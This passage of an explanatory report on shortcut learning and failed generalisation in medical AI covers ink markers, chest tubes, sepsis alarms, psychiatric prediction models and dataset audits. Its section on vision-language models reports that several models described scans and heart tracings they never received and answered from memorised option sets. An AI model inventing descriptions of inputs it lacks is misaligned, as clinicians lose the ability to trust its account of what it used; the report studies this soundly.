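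DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers on individual X-rays, whereas Winkler and colleagues measured how ink markings on skin affected accuracy across a whole test set. Winkler's group tested only one product and a small number of melanomas, however, and did not establish where the network learned to associate ink with cancer. The obvious source is dermatologists' habit of marking suspicious moles before surgery.

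The cropped images produced 14 fewer false alarms than the uncropped images that had no ink, a difference that ink can't explain. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and anything else in the frame, and makes the mole fill more of the picture. At least one of those changes must have affected the network's classifications.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a tube

Removing a chest tube from an X-ray is much harder than cropping out ink, so researchers often compare patients who have a feature like this with patients who don't. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared collapsed lungs in the NIH archive that had been treated with a chest tube with untreated ones. The network was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when there was no tube.

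An overall score can hide this. Suppose 60% of patients with a collapsed lung and 5% of other patients have a tube. A network that detected only tubes would have an AUC of 0.775. If patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube were removed from the test set, the AUC would fall to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, because every remaining tube would belong to a patient without a collapsed lung.

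With a real network, the drop is harder to interpret. Small collapses are hard to see, and doctors often leave them to heal by themselves, so even a network that ignored tubes might do worse on untreated patients. Treated patients could also be the harder cases, because a tube allows the lung to re-expand and little collapse may remain by the time of the X-ray. Subgroup scores alone can't separate these possibilities. A researcher could compare collapses of similar size, or check whether radiologists reading the same images struggle with the same patients.

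An emergency department needs a network that finds untreated collapsed lungs, so a low score on those patients is a good reason not to buy one, whether the network relied on chest tubes or the cases were hard. The developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to collect more examples of small collapses or to stop the network from using tubes.

### Predicting a tumour's mutations from its appearance

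The same difficulty affects a much larger study of cancer. A March 2026 statement from the University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, describes an analysis in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* of samples from more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The models in the study use microscope images to predict biomarkers, which are molecular features of a tumour that help doctors choose a treatment. Without such models, a laboratory would have to test the tissue.

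One of the university's examples is a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the cell's DNA repair machinery has failed. A model can score well at predicting the mutation by detecting MSI. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and the mutation occurs in half of those and in 5% of the other 800. A model that detected MSI perfectly and used no other information would have an AUC of 0.80 across all the tumours, but only 0.5 within each group.

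According to the university, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with MSI or only at high-grade breast cancers, whose cells look most abnormal. The university takes this as evidence that the models depended on shortcuts. That may well be right, but accuracy would also fall in a model that used no shortcuts, because patients within a subgroup are more alike.

Suppose a model uses a genuine sign of a biomarker to sort 400 tumours into four equal groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of tumours have the biomarker. Its AUC is 0.76 over all 400 tumours but 0.60 over the top two groups alone. The model uses the sign equally well in both tests, but the second leaves out the easy comparisons between the lowest and highest groups. A fall from 0.76 to 0.60 could therefore come from a shortcut or from the loss of these easy comparisons. A fall to 0.5 within every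 subgroup would be strong evidence of a shortcut.

The Warwick team also made a comparison that avoids this problem, because the cases can't be harder for one method than for the other. They compared the deep learning models with tumour grade, which a pathologist already assigns by looking at the tumour under a microscope. On certain tasks, grade alone predicted the biomarker with around 75% accuracy, and the models reached just over 80%. Similarly, in the COVID-19 voice study, a few questions about symptoms did about as well as the audio network. The Warwick result is better evidence about how useful the models are than about how they work, since a model could gain those few points from real signs of the biomarker or from another correlated feature.

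MSI is part of the disease, unlike ink or a metal token. A model that relies on it may work at a new hospital if MSI and BRAF mutations also occur together there. But at every hospital it will fail for patients who have one without the other, and they could receive the wrong drug. The university concludes that the models should not replace molecular tests but could still help with screening and research. This is reasonable because a laboratory test can follow a screening result and correct it.

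### Reading a diet from a knee X-ray

In some experiments, researchers train a network to predict something that the image doesn't directly show. In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. An X-ray can reveal other facts about patients that correlate with diet, such as their sex or the clinic they attended.

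Researchers ran the same type of experiment when they hid the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays and covered the rashes in monkeypox photographs. These experiments set a useful standard for judging published scores. The rebuilt CheXNet had an AUC of 0.750 for pneumonia at the NIH, hardly better than the beer result. Pneumonia does show on X-rays, so CheXNet may still have used the lungs, but an AUC of about 0.75 doesn't prove by itself that a network has found the disease. A team that claims to have found a surprising new signal in a medical image needs evidence beyond such a score.

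### Medical questions without their pictures

Vision-language models accept text and images and answer in words. Companies often report these models' scores on medical exam questions, and a high score seems to imply that a model can read the accompanying scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* with the images removed. Each question included a short case description. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

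| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

Most of the models kept most of their score without the images, and GPT-5 lost fewer than 4 points on the JAMA questions. A good doctor can often name the likely diagnosis from the patient's age, history and symptoms, so this is not necessarily a fault in the models. But it does make the JAMA questions a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

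Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many asked little more than what the diagnosis was. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Without the images, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%, too high to be explained by luck. GPT-5's score rose to 66.3% with the images.

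The models could have memorised the answers, since many of these questions are available online, or they could have found clues in the options. To investigate, the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell as they replaced more options, and reached 20% when all four wrong options were new. If the model had memorised only the right answer, its score should not have fallen so far, so it must have relied largely on the original set of options. It may have memorised the whole set, or picked the diagnosis that the other options were chosen to resemble. With the image, the same replacements raised the score to 90.9%, because the image makes irrelevant diagnoses easy to rule out.

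Some of the paper's other tests are less convincing. Reordering the answer options lowered GPT-5's score without the image from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of 10 questions, and raised its score with the image from 66.3% to 70.9%, a difference of eight. The researchers attribute the drop to reliance on option order and the rise mainly to chance. The other models' scores also fell without the image, but they answered the same 175 questions, so their results are not fully independent evidence. In another test, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", and scores rose by 5 to 8 points. They interpret this as a failure to admit uncertainty, but the prompts told the models to reply only with an option, and guessing among four options instead of five would raise a score from 20% to 25%.

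In their most demanding test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image about half the time, although the researchers describe the drop as a collapse. They acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to read. The results suggest that the models' answers depended on both the image and prior associations, and that those associations often outweighed the image.

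Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, repeated the experiment in Italian with a partly different set of models. They took 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, chosen because each appeared to require its image, and replaced every image with a blank one. Each model answered every question ten times.

| Model | Correct with the image | Correct with a blank | Drop in points |
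|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Human candidates averaged 74.8% in 2024, and three of the models scored higher without the images. Many of the questions therefore either did not need an image or had appeared in the models' training data, a possibility the researchers did not test. In one question, the text described an old man's raised, rough, brown lesion in enough detail for GPT-4o to identify it as a harmless growth.

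Felizzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relied most on the images. But they also report that it lost points largely by refusing to answer, as it had in Gu and colleagues' experiment, where it scored 3.4% on the 175 questions. A refusal suggests the model detected that the image was missing, and refusing is the safer behaviour in a clinic. But it doesn't show how well the model uses an image when it has one.

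The other models often described images they had not received. GPT-5-mini, given a blank in place of a heart tracing, described a slow pulse and an atrial rate faster than the ventricular one, and correctly diagnosed heart block. Gemini 2.0 Flash described bright and dark areas in two missing brain scans and gave the wrong answer. A doctor who read either explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the image was missing. A model's description of an image is therefore poor evidence that it used the image, even when the diagnosis is right.

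Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so these scores may not apply to current products. A newer model with better vision might do much better on the swapped pictures, and Gu and colleagues found that performance under their stress tests had improved modestly from one generation of models to the next. The results for the missing pictures are more likely to still hold, because a model with more medical knowledge should find it easier to answer from the text alone, and the exam score would then be an even poorer measure of how it reads images. A good test of a current model would use questions that have never been online, so that the model could not remember the answers, and would swap the images instead of deleting them, so that it could not refuse because of a blank.

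## Tests at new hospitals and records of models in use

Two hospitals usually differ in many ways, so experiments that change one feature of an image can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose when it moves between them. To measure the loss, someone has to run the model at the new hospital. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected 83 studies that had used outside data to test deep learning models that read medical images. The studies covered 86 models, almost half of them for chest images.

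Of the 86 models, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data than on the internal data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 models (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade-press report on the review, adds that about 46% changed little and fewer than 5% improved by 0.05 or more.

The external test sets were much smaller than the development sets, so some large changes in performance must be due to chance. But chance would produce large gains as often as large losses, and the losses were about ten times as common, so most of them have another cause. That cause may not be a difference at the new hospital. If a team picks the model that scores best on its internal test set, that score is inflated and will fall on new data from any hospital, including its own.

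Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. This is weak evidence that none matters, because the 86 models covered many diseases and body parts, and the papers often described their methods poorly. The review may also be too optimistic or too pessimistic about radiology models in general. Teams can leave failed external tests unpublished, and an external test can be too easy. In *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, Pearson quotes the reviewers' remark that a public set of breast ultrasounds "contained very straightforward examples".

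Some losses in AUC are much larger than 0.10. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* compares three published models, whose reported AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.95, with three that the researchers trained themselves. On three external datasets, all six models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65.

Developers now often start from a foundation model and adapt it to a medical task. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) identified 705 studies of such adaptations published up to August 2026. They could confirm an independent external test in 173 (24.5%), and only 10 (1.4%) reported on calibration or uncertainty.

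### Splitting a loss into its parts

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because the patients are harder to diagnose, the hospital defines the disease differently, its machines differ or a shortcut has stopped working. If researchers have recorded which kinds of patient each hospital treats, they can at least separate the first cause from the rest.

Suppose a model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones at the development hospital, where 60% of cases are severe. Its sensitivity there is 74%. At a new hospital only 30% of cases are severe, and the model finds 90% of the severe cases and 40% of the mild ones, so its sensitivity is 55%. The change is

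Σ (q − p) · r + Σ q · (s − r)

where the sums run over the groups of patients, *p* and *q* are a group's share of cases at the old and new hospital, and *r* and *s* are the model's sensitivity in that group at each. The first sum is the effect of case mix and comes to −12 points. The second is the change within groups and comes to −7 points.

This division depends partly on the order in which the analyst makes the changes. If the analyst changes the sensitivities first and the mix second, case mix accounts for 15 points and the change within groups for 4. The method also works only for recorded differences. The change within groups includes the effects of any unrecorded differences, such as how long patients had been ill, along with those of scanners, labels and shortcuts.

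A change in prevalence alone, which harms calibration but not the AUC, also changes precision, the share of positive results that are correct.

### Ten COVID-19 designs in Leeds and Granada

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published network designs on 20,515 X-rays from a British national database. The images came from 25 hospital centres, none in the Leeds area. The researchers then tested the networks on 824 other images from the database, 11,204 from the Leeds hospitals and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. They also tested them on a subset of the Leeds patients that excluded anyone with another kind of pneumonia. The table gives average AUCs over five training runs.

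| Design | National database | Leeds | Leeds subset, no other pneumonia | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception Net | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| xViTCOS | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SSL-AM | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MAG-SD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| CoroNet | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ECOVNet | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| COVID-Net | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| FuseNet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
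| COVID-CAPS | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Residual attention | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Many of the papers that introduced these designs had reported AUCs above 0.90, but none of the designs reached 0.80 on the national database. They had trained on images from the same source, so a change of hospital can't explain the gap. It most likely arose because the original papers used easier or biased data, but the benchmark can't show how much of the original scores came from shortcuts and how much from easy controls or leakage. Because Harkness and colleagues retrained the networks, their results also don't show how the original versions would have performed in Leeds.

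The move to Leeds did almost no harm to performance. Nine of the ten AUCs were as high as on the national database or higher, although the paper describes a marginal decrease in performance. Precision fell, from 53% to 34% for Xception Net, the best design, because only 16% of the Leeds test images were positive, against about 33% of those from the database. At the database's prevalence, Xception Net's sensitivity and specificity in Leeds would have given a precision of about 57%.

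Removing patients with other pneumonias raised every AUC, by between 0.05 and 0.11. Distinguishing COVID-19 from similar diseases was evidently much of the difficulty, so a test set with mostly healthy controls would overstate performance. The subset included only patients whose pneumonia status was on record, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. The nearly perfect precision reported for this subset means little, because the published figures imply that roughly nine in ten of its images were positive, so almost any positive result would have been correct.

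Every AUC was 0.02 to 0.10 lower in Granada than in Leeds, and sensitivity fell much further. Xception Net's sensitivity fell from 65% to 30%, while its specificity, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 77% to 95%. The network gave lower scores to infected and uninfected patients alike, so many cases fell below the fixed threshold of 0.5. The clearest example is ECOVNet, whose AUC hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.70, while its sensitivity fell from 52% to 18%. A hospital could recover much of the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but it would also get more false alarms.

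Milder disease in Granada may explain some of the missed cases. Radiologists had graded the 426 positive X-rays there by severity, and the benchmark reports Xception Net's misses for each grade.

| Severity on the X-ray | Cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| No visible signs | 76 | 99% |
| Mild | 100 | about 94% |
| Moderate | 171 | about 70% |
| Severe | 79 | 33% |

But severity alone is an implausible explanation. The network found only 67% of the severe cases in Granada. If it detected each grade of disease at the same rate in Leeds as in Granada, more than 90% of the Leeds cases would have to be severe to give an overall sensitivity of 65%. The Leeds cases included anyone with a positive swab within a six-week window around the X-ray, and many of them must have had mild disease or clear lungs.

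The direction of the X-ray beam fits the pattern better. In the training data, 83% of positive images were taken from front to back, the usual method for patients too ill to stand, compared with 65% of negative images. A network that relied on direction alone would have an AUC of 0.59 on those images. All the Granada images were taken from back to front, so such a network would tend to give everyone there a negative result. In Leeds, Xception Net also gave more false alarms on front-to-back images, although those patients may have had other illnesses that look like COVID-19. Comparing only back-to-front images from both cities would test this more directly.

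Harkness and colleagues emphasized the labels more. In Granada, an X-ray counted as positive only if the patient had a positive swab within 24 hours of it. A short window excludes people who recovered weeks earlier, but it can include people whose lungs are not yet affected, so the change could have raised or lowered sensitivity. The researchers found signs that their own labels were noisy too. False positives were most common in X-rays taken one to five days outside the window, so some of them may have been correct predictions.

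### COVID-19 tools that reached patients

Records of these tools in use give more detail about their introduction than about patient outcomes. Born and colleagues described a CT system in 16 hospitals. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (Antony, Kakileti and colleagues, 2023) lists four X-ray tools that developers launched during the pandemic: CAD4COVID, qXR, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and XraySetu. XraySetu gave doctors in India an automated reading over WhatsApp, which was useful in rural areas with few radiologists.

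WhatsApp compresses images, sometimes by as much as 95%. To find out whether this matters, Antony and colleagues assembled 6,562 pairs of X-rays, each an original and the version WhatsApp delivered. Several standard networks changed their diagnosis between the two versions in a significant portion of cases. The compressed images also made the networks rely more on areas outside the lungs.

A changed diagnosis is unusually easy to explain here because both images in a pair show the same patient, with the same disease and label, and differ only in compression. However, the experiment used research networks, so it doesn't establish how often compression changed the answers doctors received from XraySetu.

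### Predicting recovery from schizophrenia

The best-known failure outside imaging is in psychiatric treatment. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,513 patients, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks. They used penalised regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors, with 217 predictors such as symptoms, blood tests and psychiatric history.

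They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for random predictions. It averaged 0.72 when they tested each model on its own training patients, 0.60 when they cross-validated within a trial and 0.54 when they applied each model to the other four trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

Two thirds of the total drop, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurred before any model was tested outside its own trial. This part is ordinary overfitting, as expected with so many predictors. The smallest trial had 99 patients and 24 remissions, or about one remission for every nine predictors. The disagreement is about the remaining drop of 0.06.

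Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the predictions may have been poor because the trials enrolled different kinds of patient, because they did not collect the right data or enough of it, or because outcomes depend on the details of each trial. They concede that predictions were poor even between the most similar trials, and that the drug companies had run the trials more uniformly than ordinary clinics would manage. Both facts make it less likely that differences between trials were the main problem.

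Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive and drew training and test patients at random from all of them, which removed any systematic difference between the two groups. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo), the same kind of regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.54, the figure Chekroud and colleagues had found between trials. The balanced accuracy of a random forest fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

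Too many useless predictors are therefore enough to produce the result. They may not be the actual cause, though, because the 184 real predictors that the random numbers replaced may have contained some information. Hieronymus and colleagues also chose their 33 predictors partly for their promise in preliminary analyses. If those analyses used the same trials, the scores may be slightly inflated.

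To look for differences between trials directly, they then trained a combination of five methods on 17 trials and tested it on the eighteenth, repeating this for every trial. In 16 of the 18 cases, the result was within the range expected for a random sample of patients. On three further trials without a placebo group, balanced accuracy reached 0.68. The researchers don't rule out that differences between trials had some effect, and they call their results far from clinically useful. The models may have learned little more than that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

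Other psychiatric models have transferred with little loss of performance. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports on models of remission in two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy was 62% to 69% within the groups and 64% to 66% when the researchers applied each model to the other group. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, models from three Dutch organisations, with 6,452 patients in total, had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 both at their own sites and at each other's. Chekroud and colleagues' title is too broad if it suggests that clinical prediction models in general don't transfer.

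### An alarm for sepsis

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 hospital stays in three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough test.

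In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Its AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, two thirds of the total. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

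Epic replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But changing the threshold would not change the AUC, and with an AUC of 0.63, a hospital can catch more cases only by accepting many more false alarms.

The timing of the predictions explains much of the gap between the two AUCs. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they also included scores from the first three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range Epic reported. Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis, which depended partly on when doctors acted, and its model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate without giving an early warning.

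A later Michigan study (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. The model's AUC was again about 0.62 when they used predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to respond. Epic's model seems to have had a weakness similar to that of Vallée's hypothetical warning system, which relied on test orders. Epic's model would have had this weakness at the development hospitals too, so this part of the shortfall was not a failure to generalize.

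The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one American network in 2023 and found that it performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. These are associations among only nine hospitals, so other local differences could explain them.

Epic revised the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The new version relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of onset, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Retraining can improve the AUC, but changing the threshold can't. The Michigan results are for the original model, so they don't show how well the revised one works.

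### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can also be less useful than expected even if its accuracy does not fall. Google developed a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, with a sensitivity and specificity above 90% on archived images. In 2018 and 2019, Beede and colleagues observed nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too poor to grade. Nurses had taken many of the images in rooms that they couldn't darken. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. At one clinic, the connection failed for two hours and staff screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200. Under the study's rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the journey might be unnecessary.

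Suppose 1,000 patients have the disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 21% of them and detects the disease in 90% of the rest. It will find 711 cases and miss 79. What happens to the 210 patients whose photographs it rejected depends on whether they can travel to the specialist, which the AUC doesn't measure. If half of them never see the specialist, screening will miss another 105 patients, for a total of 184.

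Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked and did not measure diagnostic accuracy. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured it in 2022 within the Thai national screening programme, and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for sight-threatening disease. Together, the two studies support lighting, equipment and workflow as the explanation, and give little reason to suspect a shortcut. Neither study shows how many patients lost their sight because they never reached a specialist, or how many kept it because the system found their disease early.

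### Should a model work everywhere?

In 2020, Futoma and colleagues called generalisability a "myth" and argued that researchers should stop treating it as the goal. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices, and all of these change over time. A model built to work everywhere would have to ignore local information that makes it more accurate at a particular hospital. Futoma and colleagues would rather know when, how and why a model works, and they regard a model that helps patients at one hospital as a success even if it fails at another. Youssef and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed replacing external validation with repeated tests at each hospital that uses a model.

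Several of the cases above support this position. A Thai clinic could not have learned from a single external AUC that its rooms were too bright, and Epic now recommends local training. Chekroud and colleagues likewise describe testing a model on later patients from the same setting as a "limited but pragmatic path". The earlier marker calculation also supports keeping a local association for as long as it holds.

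Many hospitals and clinics can't build their own models. By Riley and colleagues' formula, a sepsis model with 20 candidate weights and an expected R² of 0.06 needs data from about 2,900 hospital stays. Michigan Medicine has that many in a month. A rural clinic with one nurse and a camera will never collect enough labelled photographs to train a network, so it needs a model that was trained elsewhere but still works there. The designs trained without any Leeds images did just as well at Leeds. Those results and the Dutch models are evidence that this is possible, at least within one country. No model will work everywhere, as Futoma and colleagues argue, but a developer can aim for a defined group of hospitals.

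Testing a model at another hospital can also reveal risks to patients at the development hospital. A model can score well overall on local patients while relying on a shortcut, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A test at a hospital that uses tubes differently may expose the shortcut. Repeated local testing would detect a problem after a change in scanners or treatment policy, but only once the model had made mistakes on real patients. A hospital about to replace its scanners could find those mistakes beforehand by testing the model at a hospital that already uses the new ones.

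## Trials of remedies: better data, altered training and audits

If a network loses accuracy at a new hospital and its developers blame the lettering on the films, they can erase the lettering, retrain the network and test it there again. If accuracy recovers, the lettering was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the lettering may have been harmless, or the retrained network may rely on another shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warned can happen. A lower score at the development hospital is weak evidence either way, because removing either a shortcut or a real sign of disease lowers the score.

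### Matching the patients

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the source of an image doesn't predict the diagnosis. Two experiments described earlier came close to testing this. Zech and colleagues' network seemed to do better in Indiana after training on hospitals with equal pneumonia rates, and Zhang and colleagues' network lost little accuracy elsewhere after training on matched patients. Both results fit the shortcut explanation. Training on matched data also lowered both networks' internal scores, which makes a paper harder to publish.

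Matching patients after recruitment can discard most of the data. In the British voice study, nearly all the infected participants came from one source and nearly all the uninfected from another. Pairing each infected person with an uninfected one from the same source would leave at most 1,126 pairs, or 6% of the 37,018 participants recruited by November 2021, before any matching on age or symptoms. Recruiting both groups at the same clinics avoids most of this loss but takes time that few teams thought they had in early 2020.

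### Removing text and background

Developers can try to clean an existing archive. Selby and colleagues built AutoQC, free software that standardises the brightness of chest X-rays, paints over lettering, crops empty borders and flags unsuitable images for a radiologist to check. They developed and tested it on data from 39 centres in seven countries. It removed all the lettering from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none. It left some or all of the lettering on under 3%. It also painted over part of the lungs in about one image in 200, because it misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text. The software took about 17 seconds per image on a large computer. At that rate, cleaning the 112,120 images of the NIH archive would take about 22 days.

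The team tested how removing text from films affected networks that identify the direction of the X-ray beam, which staff often print on the film. A network trained on the original films became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had been relying on the label. Cleaning the training films prevented this, and networks trained on them did well whether or not the test films had text. Selby and colleagues did not repeat the test with a network that diagnoses disease. The beam direction can itself be a shortcut for such a network, as it may have been in Granada, and it remains visible in the anatomy after the text is removed.

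A more drastic approach is to remove everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained one network to outline the lungs and others to classify 2,678 X-rays from eight sources as COVID-19, other lung opacity or normal. With the background removed, the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83. The F1 score for recognising which collection an image came from also fell, from 0.93 to 0.78, so the background carried much of the information about the source. But removing the background can't remove differences in sharpness and contrast, and the networks could still recognise images from the archive that supplied most of the normal X-rays, with an F1 score of 0.91.

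Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks on segmented COVID-19 images from one collection and tested them on COVID-19 images from others. The average F1 score was 0.74 and the best AUC was 0.90. These scores are encouraging, but the team did not run the same test on networks trained on whole images, so the result doesn't show that segmentation improved transfer. The training and test sets also drew their negative images from the same archive.

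### Auditing for rulers, cameras and dates

Developers can clean a dataset only if they know what to remove. An audit can suggest candidates before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) scores each recorded attribute of an image for utility (how much it reveals about the label) and detectability (how well a network can recognise it in the image). An attribute has to score high on both to be a useful shortcut.

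Rulers in skin photographs are an example. Dermatologists often lay a small ruler beside a mole that worries them. Suppose an archive has 200 malignant and 800 benign moles, with a ruler beside 120 of the malignant ones and 160 of the benign ones. Utility is the mutual information between attribute *A* and label *Y*:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Before looking for a ruler, the uncertainty about malignancy is 0.72 bits. Knowing whether there is a ruler reduces it to 0.64 on average, so the ruler's utility is 0.08 bits, or about 12% of the original uncertainty. (The published scores also include an adjustment for chance.)

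To measure detectability, the auditors train a network to find rulers and compare its predictions, *Â*, with the truth. A simple accuracy score would mislead them, because a network that recognised cancer could guess that a ruler was likely without seeing one. They therefore calculate the information that the predictions carry about rulers among moles with the same diagnosis:

I(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

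Pavlak and colleagues tested this correction with an invented attribute, which they recorded as present more often for malignant moles without changing the photographs. Networks trained to detect it did well above chance, but the corrected score was indistinguishable from zero. They then added real artefacts, such as noise and image compression, to the photographs in 36 combinations of artefact type and strength of association. The audit detected the artefact in 32 of them. The four it missed all involved very light compression, which did not measurably harm diagnostic networks. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally reduced AUC more when the association reversed.

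In HAM10000, a public archive of skin photographs from two sites, rulers ranked third in concern, behind image source and the patient's skin colour and ahead of surgical ink. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) extended the method to text and tables, named it G-AUDIT, and applied it to a larger archive of 25,331 skin images. Some of the scores show why an audit needs both measures.

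| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

A network can recognise skin colour fairly well, but skin colour does not help it predict malignancy in this archive. Age predicts malignancy but is hard to read from the photograph. The year and the image height are both predictive and easy to detect, probably because they identify the camera or clinic, even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Using a planted attribute, they estimated that a shortcut of this strength could lower the AUC by up to about 0.2 if the association changed for the worse. In records of intensive care patients, one easily detectable attribute was whether anyone had recorded a temperature.

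G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, and Selby and colleagues found that one routine description field in X-ray files gave the direction of the image in only 56.5% of cases. A high score also does not prove there is a problem, since age, for example, is a legitimate clue to skin cancer. To confirm that a suspect attribute matters, a developer has to break its association with the label, retrain the model and test it.

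### Changing how the network trains

If the developer knows which attribute is misleading, several training methods can discourage the network from using it. Müller and Berens compared these methods on the same data. In one task, networks had to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert X-rays. The researchers selected the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. A set of 1,000 such images might include 475 men with an effusion, 475 women without one, 25 men without one and 25 women with one.

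Rebalancing repeats the exceptions during training until all four groups are equally common, so that sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. Here, each exception would appear 19 times.

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to read the patient's sex from the features the network has extracted. The network adjusts those features to minimise

L = L(disease) − λ · L(sex)

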